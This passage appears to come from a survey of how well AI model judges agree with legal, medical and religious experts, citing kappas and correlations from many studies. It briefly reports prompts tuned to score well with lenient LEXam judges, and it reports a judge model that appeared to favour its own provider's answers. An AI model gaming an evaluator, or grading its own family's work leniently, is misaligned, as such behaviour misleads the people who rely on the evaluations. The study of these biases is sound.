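Older models did much worse on a harder yes-or-no question. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had a legal expert decide whether sets of passages from human rights cases supported, and were sufficient for, the finding of a violation. Three open models from 2024 or earlier agreed with the expert at kappas between −.23 and .40. With only 30 sets of passages, even the highest kappa is very uncertain (its confidence interval runs from .05 to .71), and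 no second expert judged the passages to show how hard the task was.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines many small criteria into a score for each answer. The benchmark has 850 questions on Chinese legal practice and about 12,500 criteria written by experts. Its three tasks are consulting with a client, analysing a case and drafting a court document. In the consultation task, clients tell muddled or incomplete stories, and the criteria list the facts a lawyer would need to ask about. To choose a model judge, Shi and colleagues sampled at least 10% of the questions in each legal domain and had three experts grade every response. They then correlated the experts' scores with those of three models from late 2025.

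| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | .81 | .71 | .47 |
| Qwen3-Max | .61 | .75 | .85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | .81 | .72 | .86 |

Shi and colleagues chose Gemini. Nagl reports correlations of .84 to .88 between one expert and the experts' mean, compared with .72 to .86 for Gemini. This comparison probably favours the experts, because an expert's own scores would normally make up a third of that mean. If they did, the experts correlated with each other at only about .56 to .66, and a fourth expert would have correlated at about .66 to .75 with the mean of the other three. Gemini would then have been at least as close to the panel as a fourth expert.

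Gemini's figures are slightly inflated because they come from the same sample that Shi and colleagues used to select it. The benchmark has only 60 consultation questions and 40 drafting questions, so a 10% sample could contain as few as six and four, respectively. Still, the results vary so much by task that a lawyer should not assume a model that assesses case analyses well will also assess client interviews well.

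LeMAJ is a method for checking answers without criteria written in advance or a reference answer. The judge splits an answer into separate legal points and checks each against the source documents. Suppose a lease lets the tenant leave after 12 months with 60 days' notice by post, and an AI system gets both periods right but says the notice can be sent by email. A judge that gives one overall verdict might accept this answer because most of it is right. LeMAJ's judge can mark the two periods as correct and the delivery method as wrong, so a lawyer can see where the mistake is. The method also covers omissions.

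According to Nagl, a standard judge's correctness scores correlated with those of legal experts at only .02 to .08. LeMAJ, which splits answers into separate points, reached .70 on questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, but only .26 on the study's own data, still far from matching the experts. Working with separate points also raised the experts' agreement with each other on correctness from .77 to .88.

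Nagl points out that splitting an answer into parts organises the checking but does not determine how much each part is worth. In the lease example, two out of three would be a generous mark if the email has no legal effect and the tenant owes another year's rent.

### Grading a whole answer

A student needs the judge to grade their own script correctly. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on 205 student scripts from four final exams at leading American law schools. One of the six professors who ran the study told the ABA Journal that they used old exams that professors had already graded and gave the model the actual rubrics.

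With the rubric, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at .78 to .93, depending on the exam. With a bare prompt, the range was .66 to .80. If the grades follow a bell curve, a correlation of .93 means that GPT-5 would put two randomly chosen students in the same order as the professor about 88% of the time, and a correlation of .78 means about 78%. A correlation would not reveal whether GPT-5 grades everyone too generously. That does less harm in the many American law schools that grade on a curve, where a student's grade depends largely on rank, than in Germany, where the pass mark is fixed.

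These figures are well above the .58 for pairs of professors in Klein and Hart's study, but GPT-5 had the advantage of using the rubric of the person whose grades it had to match, while Klein and Hart's professors each used their own standards. A fairer comparison would be with a second professor using the same rubric. The GPT-5 study has a second set of human grades for only one question. On that question, the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, although the difference was not statistically significant.

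Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that models can "roughly approximate the grading of a law professor", a more modest claim than the article's title.

BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, allows a better comparison with human graders. Three reviewers graded 45 answers blind, 15 of them written by models. The judge had a reference solution and ten general criteria drawn from German marking practice. Nagl reports that its grades correlated at .76 with the reviewers' mean, while the reliability of a single reviewer was .63. By the formula for panel means, a fourth reviewer would correlate with that mean at about .73, so the judge was roughly as close to the panel as another reviewer would have been. (The true figure for a fourth reviewer may be somewhat higher, because the .63 counts differences in severity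 as error.)

The judge's kappa with the reviewers was .60 on whether an answer passed. If both pass about half the answers, they agree on 80% of them, so one candidate in five would pass with one and fail with the other. Hufeld's experiment showed that human correctors can be just as divided around the pass mark. The judge differed from the reviewers most on presentation and on results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's. German law protects candidates who reason differently if their reasoning is defensible, so a judge can treat them unfairly even when its average agreement with reviewers is good.

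LEXam, first published in 2025, tests AI systems on Swiss law exams. Its model judge compares each answer with a professor's reference answer, and it passed the alternative annotator test against three experts. However, the experts' weighted kappa with each other was only .49, which makes the pass less impressive. Nagl and colleagues tuned prompts to score well with particular LEXam judges, and found that prompts tuned to a lenient judge carried over to other judges better than prompts tuned to a strict one. A system's score therefore depends partly on which judge grades it.

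Agreement also varies with the difficulty and subject of the exam. On Korean bar exam questions, a model judge's scores had a correlation of .8 with attorneys' scores, but .7 on the hard questions. The attorneys' agreement with each other, .93, was measured only on easy questions, so they may also have agreed less on the hard ones. In Germany, *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, 2026) found a weighted kappa of up to .91 in public law but .60 in criminal law.

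In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge on longer, more complex documents. AI systems wrote appeal judgments for Chinese cases, using the first court's judgment and any new facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on four qualities, and four legal experts reviewed a random sample of 50 cases. The rank correlations between the model's scores and the experts' were .77 for the verdict, .71 for reasoning, .63 for the use of law and .45 for the facts.

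The scoring rules probably inflate the agreement figure for the verdict. A draft automatically gets 0 if it upholds a judgment that the real court reversed, or reverses one that the court upheld, so the model judge and the experts will give many of the same drafts 0. The low agreement on facts is more worrying, because new evidence can decide an appeal and the rubric penalises drafts that ignore it.

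On whether the first judgment should be reversed, the kappa between DeepSeek and the experts was .45. Yang and colleagues call this substantial, though the conventional label is moderate. They give no figure for the experts' agreement with each other on any of these scores, so one cannot tell how much better another expert would have done. (A kappa of .83 elsewhere in the paper concerns labels for the original court cases.)

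### Three judgments that a committee failed

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had three AI systems take the 2025 exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, they must score at least 50 out of 100 and avoid making a "cardinal error", a mistake serious enough to fail them whatever their score.

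The systems were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. They took the exam after the human candidates, under the same time limit. The official committee marked their work, and all three failed. Karp and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to mark the same judgments. They gave it the correct legal analysis, along with criteria and maximum points from the committee's documents.

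| Criterion (maximum points) | Committee: GPT-4.1 / Claude / Bielik | GPT-4o: GPT-4.1 / Claude / Bielik |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 10 / 1 | 15 / 18 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 9 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

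GPT-4o's marks were closest to the committee's on language and furthest from them on law. The committee gave no points for legal provisions. It found faults including articles that do not exist, real articles that do not apply, wrongly allocated costs and, in Bielik's case, a judgment dated before the appeal. It also found that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that was not in the facts. The committee objected to the number of judges on the panel in all three judgments, but the paper is inconsistent about the right number. GPT-4o's totals for the three judgments were within five points of each other, while the committee's were up to 29 points apart.

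The marking scheme may be part of the explanation, because it only adds up points. A judgment can collect points for structure, facts and style even if one cardinal error makes it useless, and the eight criteria that Karp and colleagues list for GPT-4o include no rule for such errors. The scheme does not explain the 28 points for legal provisions, however. That criterion covers whether the judgment uses existing, necessary and applicable law, and GPT-4o gave nearly full marks even though it also had the correct analysis. A rule that fails any judgment citing a non-existent article would have helped only if GPT-4o had noticed that the article did not exist.

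The judgments were also so well written that they impressed even the committee, which found the faults only on a closer reading. GPT-4o's comments dealt mostly with surface features.

In another part of the study, GPT-4o extracted details such as filing dates and fees from 101 cases with about 97% accuracy, so it could evidently find such details when asked. It might have caught more errors if the prompt had asked whether each cited article exists and whether the judgment is dated after the appeal, but Karp and colleagues did not test this.

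Three scripts are too few to estimate how often a model judge misses grave errors. All three deserved to fail, so they also cannot show whether GPT-4o would have given a good judgment a higher mark or the same 90 points. The committee gave collective marks, so we cannot measure how much its members disagreed, but ordinary disagreement is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

GPT-4o is also a poor guide to current judges. It came last of the 24 models that Shi and colleagues tested on Chinese law, with 36% of the available points, while GPT-5.2 earned 70%. According to Nagl, models judge answers more accurately when they can solve the problem themselves, so a newer judge would probably have done better on the Polish scripts. But newer judges may still miss false citations. For citing the right statutes in Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o earned only 16% of the points, and even the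 best model, from November 2025, earned only 54%.

### Does a judge need to have read more of the country's law?

A model judge may do badly because it knows too little of the relevant country's law. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, suggest this explanation for a result from Chinese criminal law. For each of 200 cases, a small model, Qwen3-8B, listed the factors that should affect the sentence, such as the amount stolen, a confession or the victim's forgiveness. Three legal experts and three larger models rated each list from 1 to 10.

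Two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, correlated with the experts' combined ratings at .59 and .45, and GPT-4o at .32. Even Qwen was probably well short of another expert. The experts correlated with each other at .64, but if that is the average for pairs of experts, a fourth expert would correlate with the mean of three at about .73. Chen and colleagues combined the ratings by majority vote or median, which may be slightly harder to match than a mean.

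Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did worse because it had seen less Chinese legal text in training. This is plausible, but it does not explain why DeepSeek trailed Qwen by slightly more than it led GPT-4o. The explanation also fits poorly with Shi and colleagues' results, which are on Chinese law too. If exposure to Chinese law were decisive, one would expect Qwen3-Max to match the experts best on all three tasks. Instead, Google's Gemini matched them better than Qwen on two, though only narrowly on consultation, and GPT-5.1 was far ahead of Qwen on case analysis and far behind on consultation.

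The appeal cases in Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, since the models had to produce answers rather than grade them. The courts had reversed the first judgment in half of the test cases. Two models specially trained on Chinese legal text predicted the outcome correctly in only 35% and 37% of cases, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 67%. Legal training did not make up for the specialised models' weaker general ability, but it may still help, since those models were also older.

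The age of the judges may better explain Chen and colleagues' result. GPT-4o came out in 2024, this version of DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 and Qwen3-32B a month later, and agreement with the experts rose in the same order. Qwen3-32B may also have benefited from belonging to the same family as the model that wrote the lists. A related model might interpret their wording more accurately, though giving every list higher marks would not raise its correlation with the experts. Researchers would need judges of similar age and ability, and lists written by an unrelated model, to separate these explanations.

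## How closely do model judges match clinicians?

Model judges agree closely with physicians when the task is narrow and the judge is given the relevant medical guidance. Agreement varies much more when the judge has to decide whether an answer is thorough, or cautious enough given what the patient has said. Many judges are lenient and accept answers that clinicians would reject, but some are too strict. One model was slightly strict in one study and lenient in another.

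### Judges that approve nearly everything

Much of the evidence comes from HealthBench, the collection of health conversations introduced above. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. A response gains points for each desirable criterion it meets and loses points for doing something the rubric warns against, so its total can be negative. The model judge marks each criterion "met" or "not met", and researchers can compare these verdicts with those of physicians on the items that both graded.

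In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) used 6,853 of these items to choose a judge for testing a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met. Ren looked separately at the criteria physicians had marked met and those marked not met, to expose judges that approve nearly everything. All five models date from 2025. The figures below are for items on which the physicians agreed with each other.

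| Judge | Agreement on "not met" items | Agreement on "met" items | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns "met" | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 45% | 96% | 89% |
| Nemotron-253B | 55% | 93% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68% | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 70% | 72% |

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement with physicians, but it returned "met" for 55% of the criteria that they had marked not met. GPT-5 made that mistake on only 18% of those criteria, but it returned "not met" for 30% of the criteria that physicians had marked met. GPT-5's overall agreement was 13 points lower than that of a judge that never reads the response.

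Correcting for chance does not solve the problem. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the unrounded figures, is about .48 for Llama, .42 for gpt-oss-120b and .32 for GPT-5, so Llama, the lenient judge, still looks best. The plain average of agreement on "met" items and on "not met" items is 70% for Llama and 76% for both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5. By that measure, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are about equally good at telling met criteria from unmet ones, and they differ mainly in how strict they are about returning "met". The better choice between them depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm does more harm.

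Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because its share of "met" verdicts was only 3.8 percentage points below the physicians', compared with nearly 19 points for GPT-5. Its average scores should therefore be fairly close to physicians'. But it passed about a third of the criteria that physicians had marked not met, and its average was close only because it also rejected some that they had marked met. It would be unreliable for catching any particular bad answer.

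### Narrow tasks with guidance to check against

Model judges do better when they can check a text against its sources. In a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues, judges scored summaries of patients' electronic records with an established rubric for clinical documentation. The best judge reached an intraclass correlation of .818 with the human evaluators. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes this task as relatively constrained. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a median difference of zero between the judge's scores and the human ones, so the judge does not seem to have been generally lenient.

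*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) also found close agreement, in this case on real questions from surgical patients. An AI assistant at two Mayo Clinic sites answered 112 patients' questions about matters such as fasting, medication and recovery, in 1,285 interactions. Two physicians independently classified each interaction and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician joining if necessary. They first decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope, which excluded matters such as insurance. They then judged whether answers to questions within scope were accurate, complete and safe, and whether the assistant had properly declined or redirected the rest.

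The judge followed the same steps and also received approved clinical guidance. Its classification matched the physicians' in 93.1% of interactions (kappa = .852). It passed 35 of the 357 answers that the physicians had found faulty (10%) and rejected 50 of the 928 they had found acceptable (5%). The judge's reason for half of those 50 rejections was that the answer was relevant but did not address exactly what the patient had asked, such as when a symptom should fade. In another ten, the assistant had given generic or overcautious advice to seek emergency care.

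The agreement is impressive, but it was measured on a complete system with carefully written rules. Collaco and colleagues had refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions, adding examples and rules for borderline cases. The assistant and the judge ran on the same 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model misapplies a piece of guidance when it answers, it may do so again when it judges, which could explain some of the 35 missed faults. Even so, the judge caught 90% of the faulty answers.

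### Agreement varies by criterion

A single overall figure can hide large differences between criteria. Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five model judges with clinicians on answers to real questions from community health workers. According to Collaco and colleagues, the best judge was equivalent to a human on only four of 11 criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the judges performed worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Bokov and colleagues note that combining several judges into a jury brought little improvement.

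In a multicentre study by Shi and colleagues (not the group behind PLawBench), more than 400 physicians rated real cases. Bokov and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators, while Collaco and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings agreed in direction. Both descriptions could be right if the models ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the physicians but gave them different grades.

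Some early doubts about model judges came from work on mental health. In 2024 Szymanski and colleagues tested judges in dietetics and mental health and urged evaluators to keep human experts involved. Park and colleagues found very little agreement between model judges and people on mental health answers. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), Reese, Haimes and colleagues suspected that Park's ten-point scale and broad criteria had caused the low agreement. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis.

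The test used 16 messages based on published case descriptions. In one, a person says that they can grant wishes and that green shadows are trying to kill them. Four models replied to each message, and three other models judged the 64 replies. Of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the human consensus, with an overall kappa of .75. The judges' majority vote had a kappa of .74. The kappa between the two human raters was .80 before they resolved their disagreements.

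For the majority vote, kappa was .97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only .34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. Embellishment is harder to define than an explicit suggestion to see a doctor, although some cases are obvious. One model told the person who saw green shadows to create a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on the nature of their powers.

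The low figure for embellishment may mean that the judges misunderstand the criterion or that it is hard for everyone. The raters' kappa of .80 doesn't show which, because it covers all the criteria together. The figure for any one criterion is also imprecise because there were only 64 replies. The raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. The study therefore measures how well the judges match informed laypeople applying clinicians' criteria, and clinicians might have rated some replies differently.

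### Replacing a hospital's experts with a judge

Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges of German texts from a university hospital. A hospital can run such models on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. The models graded summaries of medical reports and nursing notes on a scale of 1 to 5, chose between pairs of discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters to cancer patients.

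On the nursing summaries, most judges' grades were about as close to the experts' median as the human benchmark of .82 points. On the report summaries, every judge did worse than the human benchmark of .53. The gap was widest for succinctness, where the judges were off by 1.05 to 1.40 points on average, compared with .31 to .65 on the nursing summaries. Testing a judge on nursing summaries would therefore have given a hospital a false idea of how well it would grade report summaries.

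Pakull and colleagues then asked what would change if a well-performing model judge replaced the experts. For grades, they used gpt-oss-120b with worked examples in its prompt. On average, it overrated the accuracy of report summaries by .66 points and their succinctness by 1.31, and underrated their thoroughness by .48. The same model was slightly strict on Ren's yes-or-no criteria, so leniency depends on the task as well as the model. Overrating accuracy is particularly worrying because a reader may act on a false statement in a summary.

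Overall, the judge gave a different grade from the panel in 57.2% of cases. This figure may make the judge look less reliable than it is, because the comparison treats the panel's verdict as correct and does not show how often a single expert would have differed from it. The benchmark of .53 points on a scale of whole numbers suggests that individual experts also differed from the median quite often. The judge's errors were consistently in one direction, which is stronger evidence against it than the number of errors.

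In the paired comparisons, replacing the expert panel with the judge changed the outcome for 41.7% of pairs, with a wide confidence interval of 27% to 58%. The experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with the rest tied. The judge chose the model's summary in 33.7%. A developer relying on the judge would have thought the model was much closer to human writers than the hospital's experts did.

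Judges found between 13% and 90% of the potentially harmful errors in patient letters, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that found the most, a large Qwen model, missed about one in ten, much like the judge at the Mayo Clinic. But it also raised so many false alarms that its overall agreement with the experts was the lowest of any judge. It might still be useful for a first pass if a clinician had time to check everything it flagged.

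Pakull and colleagues also found that the judges' grades were slightly closer to the experts' median where the experts agreed. They nevertheless argue that judges differ from experts most where the experts are unanimous. That result comes partly from using another measure, which compares the judge's verdict with the whole spread of expert verdicts. If all the experts give a 4, a judge's 3 falls outside the spread, but if they are divided between 3 and 4, it falls inside.

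### Answers given when information is missing

Physicians often have to recognise that they do not know enough to give advice. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether AI systems can do this and whether model judges can identify the responses that do. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models from 2026 each answered all the shortened conversations, and the same four models then judged all 200 responses. To pass, a response had to acknowledge that important information was missing, express appropriate uncertainty or ask a clarifying question.

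Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or how the model judges had graded them. One clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%, and their agreement (kappa) was .47.

| Judge or rule | Responses accepted | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | .26 | .40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | .26 | .42 |
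| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | .43 | .27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | .55 | .45 |
| At least two of the four accept | 82% | .30 | .35 |
| At least three accept | 70% | .39 | .33 |
| All four accept | 62% | .56 | .38 |

All four judges accepted significantly more responses than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5, for example, accepted 17 responses that this clinician rejected, and rejected only one that the clinician accepted. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too permissive, and Grok accepted slightly fewer responses.

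On this sample of 50 responses, Grok agreed with each clinician (kappas of .55 and .45) about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (.47). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus fell well short of that level with the stricter clinician and slightly short with the other. The sample is small, so all these figures are uncertain. The confidence interval for Grok's .55 runs from .30 to .77.

Using more judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians', because the judges tended to make the same mistake of accepting too many responses. Accepting a response when at least two of the four judges accepted it gave a kappa of only .30 with the stricter clinician. Requiring all four to accept raised this to .56, about the same as Grok alone. But this rule works mainly by making the panel stricter, and it rejected nine responses that the more lenient clinician had accepted. Of the 31 responses that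 all four judges accepted, the stricter clinician accepted only 74% and the more lenient one 84%.

The rule requiring three acceptances passed 70% of responses, the same share as the more lenient clinician, but the two often accepted different responses, so their kappa was only .33. As with Ren's choice of judge, matching the experts' overall pass rate did not ensure agreement on individual answers.

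As in the astronomy and human rights studies described above, the model judges agreed with each other more closely than the human experts did (.65 versus .47 on a version of kappa for more than two raters).

Some of the shortened conversations were poor tests. The 50 graded responses came from 33 different messages. Afrasyab classed 14 of these messages as still answerable and seven as administrative or rewriting tasks. Many of the messages were also cut off mid-word. One question ended with "only 1 line of coke s". Gemini noted the interruption, guessed the question and answered it. GPT-5.5, as judge, marked this response as overconfident, but Afrasyab allows that a clinician might reasonably accept it.

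The judges were also more lenient than both clinicians on the 28 responses to clinical questions that really did lack necessary information. They accepted 79% of these on average, compared with 46% for the stricter clinician and 68% for the other. Afrasyab, a physician who also served as a third rater, selected these responses, so the selection would be worth repeating with independent raters. The result for the full set does not depend on Afrasyab's own grades.

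The pass criterion may explain some of the leniency. A response needed only one of the three signs of caution, so a judge applying the words literally might pass a detailed treatment plan with a brief warning. A clinician might ask whether the plan would still leave the patient with unjustified confidence. The two clinicians may also have held different but defensible views about good practice. Afrasyab suggests that one clinician might want a doctor to ask questions before advising, while another might accept conditional advice that admits the uncertainty. In that case, evaluators would have to choose a policy before deciding which judge is better.

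The choice of judge also affected which model looked safest. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own answers as overconfident, the second-lowest rate among the models. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, which left GPT-5.5 close to last. Some of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. Even allowing for that, it accepted its own answers about 10 or 11 percentage points more often than expected.

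This remaining gap is not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four models, Afrasyab found a same-provider effect with a p-value of .04. The test compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so .04 (one in 24) was the lowest possible value. Each company had only one model in the study, so the result cannot show whether a judge favours its developer's models in general or only its own style of answer.

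### A jury that was too strict

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error at a public hospital in South Africa. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 inpatient cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. They then graded one AI system's diagnosis of each case from 1 to 5 on criteria including accuracy, reasoning and safety. A jury of three models from 2025 graded the same AI diagnoses against the specialists' conclusions. The jury's grades averaged about one point lower than the specialists'.

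The jury may have been stricter because it saw only the AI system's output and the reference answer. The specialists had read the patient's notes, so they could see why a different diagnosis was reasonable.

The jury nevertheless ranked the diagnoses in an order fairly close to the specialists', with a rank correlation of .68 for diagnostic accuracy. A second human panel, which also worked without the patient's notes, reached only .40. That panel graded just 30 cases, so its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .05 to .66, and the comparison slightly overstates the evidence for the jury. Still, the jury had the higher correlation on all four qualities.

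Bassett and colleagues corrected for the jurors' strictness by using the specialists' grades to convert each juror's scores to the human scale without changing their order. This removed the average difference but also squeezed the scores together near the top of the scale, shrinking the gap between the best and worst AI systems from 29% to 13%. This kind of correction helps when a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient, but not when it ranks the answers in the wrong order.

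### How often researchers check their judges

Li and colleagues found 134 healthcare studies that used model judges, published up to February 2026. The median agreement between judges and experts was 83% across 13 studies, the median Cohen's kappa was .78 across 10, and the median correlation was .69 across 13. These medians draw on at most 36 of the 134 studies (27%), and fewer if some studies supplied more than one measure. The share that checked their judges at all may be higher, because other studies may have used other methods.

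The medians probably overstate how well an untested judge would agree with clinicians, because researchers have more reason to publish validations that went well. They also combine very different tasks, with correlations from .40 to .94. The lowest were mostly in open-ended counselling and in grading clinical texts on several qualities at once. The most common judge was GPT-4o, from 2024, so current models might do better on some of these tasks, though not necessarily. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, agreed with human annotators with a kappa of .78 when checking medical concepts, but only .24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

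The choice of human standard can matter as much as the choice of model. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

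## How closely do model judges match religious scholars?

On questions of Islamic law, a model judge with a reference answer agreed with two experts about as closely as they agreed with each other. But the task was narrow, since the judge mainly had to check whether an answer matched what a particular book says. Several other studies of AI and religion lack a clear comparison between a model judge and scholars. In some, people checked a model judge's verdicts, but there is no evidence that they were scholars. In another, Christian scholars graded AI systems by hand, without a model judge. In another, a model graded Islamic essays, but there was no panel of scholars to compare it with.

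### Checking an answer against a named book

Elmahjub and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, to label each answer in IslamicLegalBench as correct, partly correct, incorrect or a refusal. The questions come from 38 legal texts written over about 1,200 years. The harder questions include the book's title, author and school, and usually the page number. An expert in Islamic law supervised the reference answers.

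One question asks for the eight things that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required a contract to specify when the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. He required only six. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false number and padded its list to eight. The reference answer gave the correct number, so a careful reader who knew no Islamic law could have marked the response incorrect, as o3 did.

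Other questions are harder to judge, such as why a debt may not be sold for another debt. The reference answer is that the rule is meant to prevent usury through delay and to avoid the risk that one side cannot collect. The judge has to recognise these two reasons in different words and decide how much to mark down an answer that omits one.

To check the judge, two experts in Islamic law separately graded 140 answers to the harder questions. They used the same written manual as the judge and did not see its labels. The judge's kappas with the two experts were .78 and .84, and the experts' kappa with each other was .73. These figures can be compared fairly because each measures agreement between two individual graders. But with only 140 answers, each has an uncertainty of roughly ±.1, so the judge's higher kappas may be due to chance.

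The lead could also arise because the judge matches texts more carefully and consistently than the experts do, even if it understands the law no better. If both experts occasionally overlook a detail in the reference, mistakes by either one lower their agreement with each other. When an expert is compared with a judge that rarely overlooks anything, only that expert's mistakes lower the agreement.

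Elmahjub and colleagues also report kappas for whether an answer contained invented content (.77 and .87 for the judge, .72 between the experts). These add little, because the grade largely determines this label. Under the manual, every incorrect answer is labeled as containing inventions and every correct answer as free of them, so graders decide only for partly correct answers.

The design also removes much of the disagreement that makes religious questions hard to grade, because two scholars who would rule differently on a contract can still agree on what a page of a Hanafi manual says. Elmahjub and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly accounts for legitimate differences between schools and periods.

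The reference probably matters a great deal, because nine models often made mistakes when they answered the questions themselves. GPT-5 did best, with 68% correct. It explained the reason for a ruling correctly about four times in five, but listed the conditions for a legal act correctly less than half the time. A judge with the same weakness might follow a plausible argument and miss a false condition. The model gpt-oss-120b answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and when its prompt included worked examples, it accepted the false premise in 44 of 51 misleading questions. Ren chose this model to judge medical answers, so a reasonable choice of judge in one field may be a poor one in another. The nine models did not include o3, so these results do not show how accurately it would answer. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

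### Agreement in English and Arabic

In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested judges in English and Arabic. Their benchmark, FiqhQA, has 120 questions on matters such as prayer, fasting and marriage. Each question is in both languages and has a separate reference answer for each of the four main Sunni schools, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The judge receives the reference and the answer to be graded, but not the question. It marks the answer correct or incorrect and rates how close the two texts are, from 1 (contradictory) to 3 (identical in meaning).

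Two people graded a sample of 48 answers in English, and two graded 48 in Arabic. The figures below are Krippendorff's alphas.

| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | .82 | .69 |
| GPT-4o with the people | .77 | .68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku with the people | .73 | .46 |

GPT-4o came close to the human level in both languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was only slightly behind it in English but far behind in Arabic. Testing Haiku only in English would have led an evaluator to badly overestimate its grading in Arabic, so a judge needs to be tested in the language it will grade. The human graders also agreed with each other less in Arabic, perhaps because the answers were harder to grade or because that pair of graders had less in common. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would grade in Arabic.

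Atif and colleagues call the human grades expert judgments but do not describe the graders' training, so the graders may or may not have been religious scholars. The study therefore shows how well the model judges match people who compare two texts.

Scholarly training could matter even for this simple task, because the schools use some words differently. The Hanafi school distinguishes *wajib* duties from *fard* duties, which are the strictest kind, while the other schools generally use the two words to mean the same thing. If the reference uses *fard* and the answer uses *wajib*, the answer may be right for a Shafi'i and wrong for a Hanafi. Atif and colleagues concede that their judging prompt does not account for such differences.

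### A kappa of .51, but between whom?

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to judge short answers about Islam. Its benchmark, IslamicFaithQA, has 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with a single reference answer. The judge labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. On 200 items, half in each language, its labels matched human verdicts 79% of the time.

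The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of .51, which it calls "inter-annotator agreement". That term normally refers to agreement between the human raters, so the .51 should not be read as the judge's kappa with them. The paper doesn't report that figure, and 79% agreement could mean a kappa of about .54 or .66, for example, depending on how often each label occurred. If the human raters reached only .51 with each other, the judge may have agreed with them about as well as another person would.

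Bhatia and colleagues do not describe the people who checked the judge, and nothing indicates that these checkers were scholars. They do describe the annotators whom they recruited through an outside company to label questions by difficulty and topic. Those annotators were all fluent in both languages and had at least a bachelor's degree.

Two of the paper's examples show where this judge can and cannot be trusted. When asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins, one system answered "at dawn, i.e., sunrise time". The judge was right to mark this incorrect, because the time for that prayer ends at sunrise. Another question asks for the main objective of training oneself to love doing good. The reference answer is true happiness, through inner peace and fulfilment. A model answered that the objective is to form a habit of good deeds, improve one's character, earn rewards and contribute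 to society. The judge marked this incorrect too, and the paper treats the verdict as an example of a benchmark catching a subtle error, but a religious scholar could reasonably object that the model's answer is at least as good as the reference.

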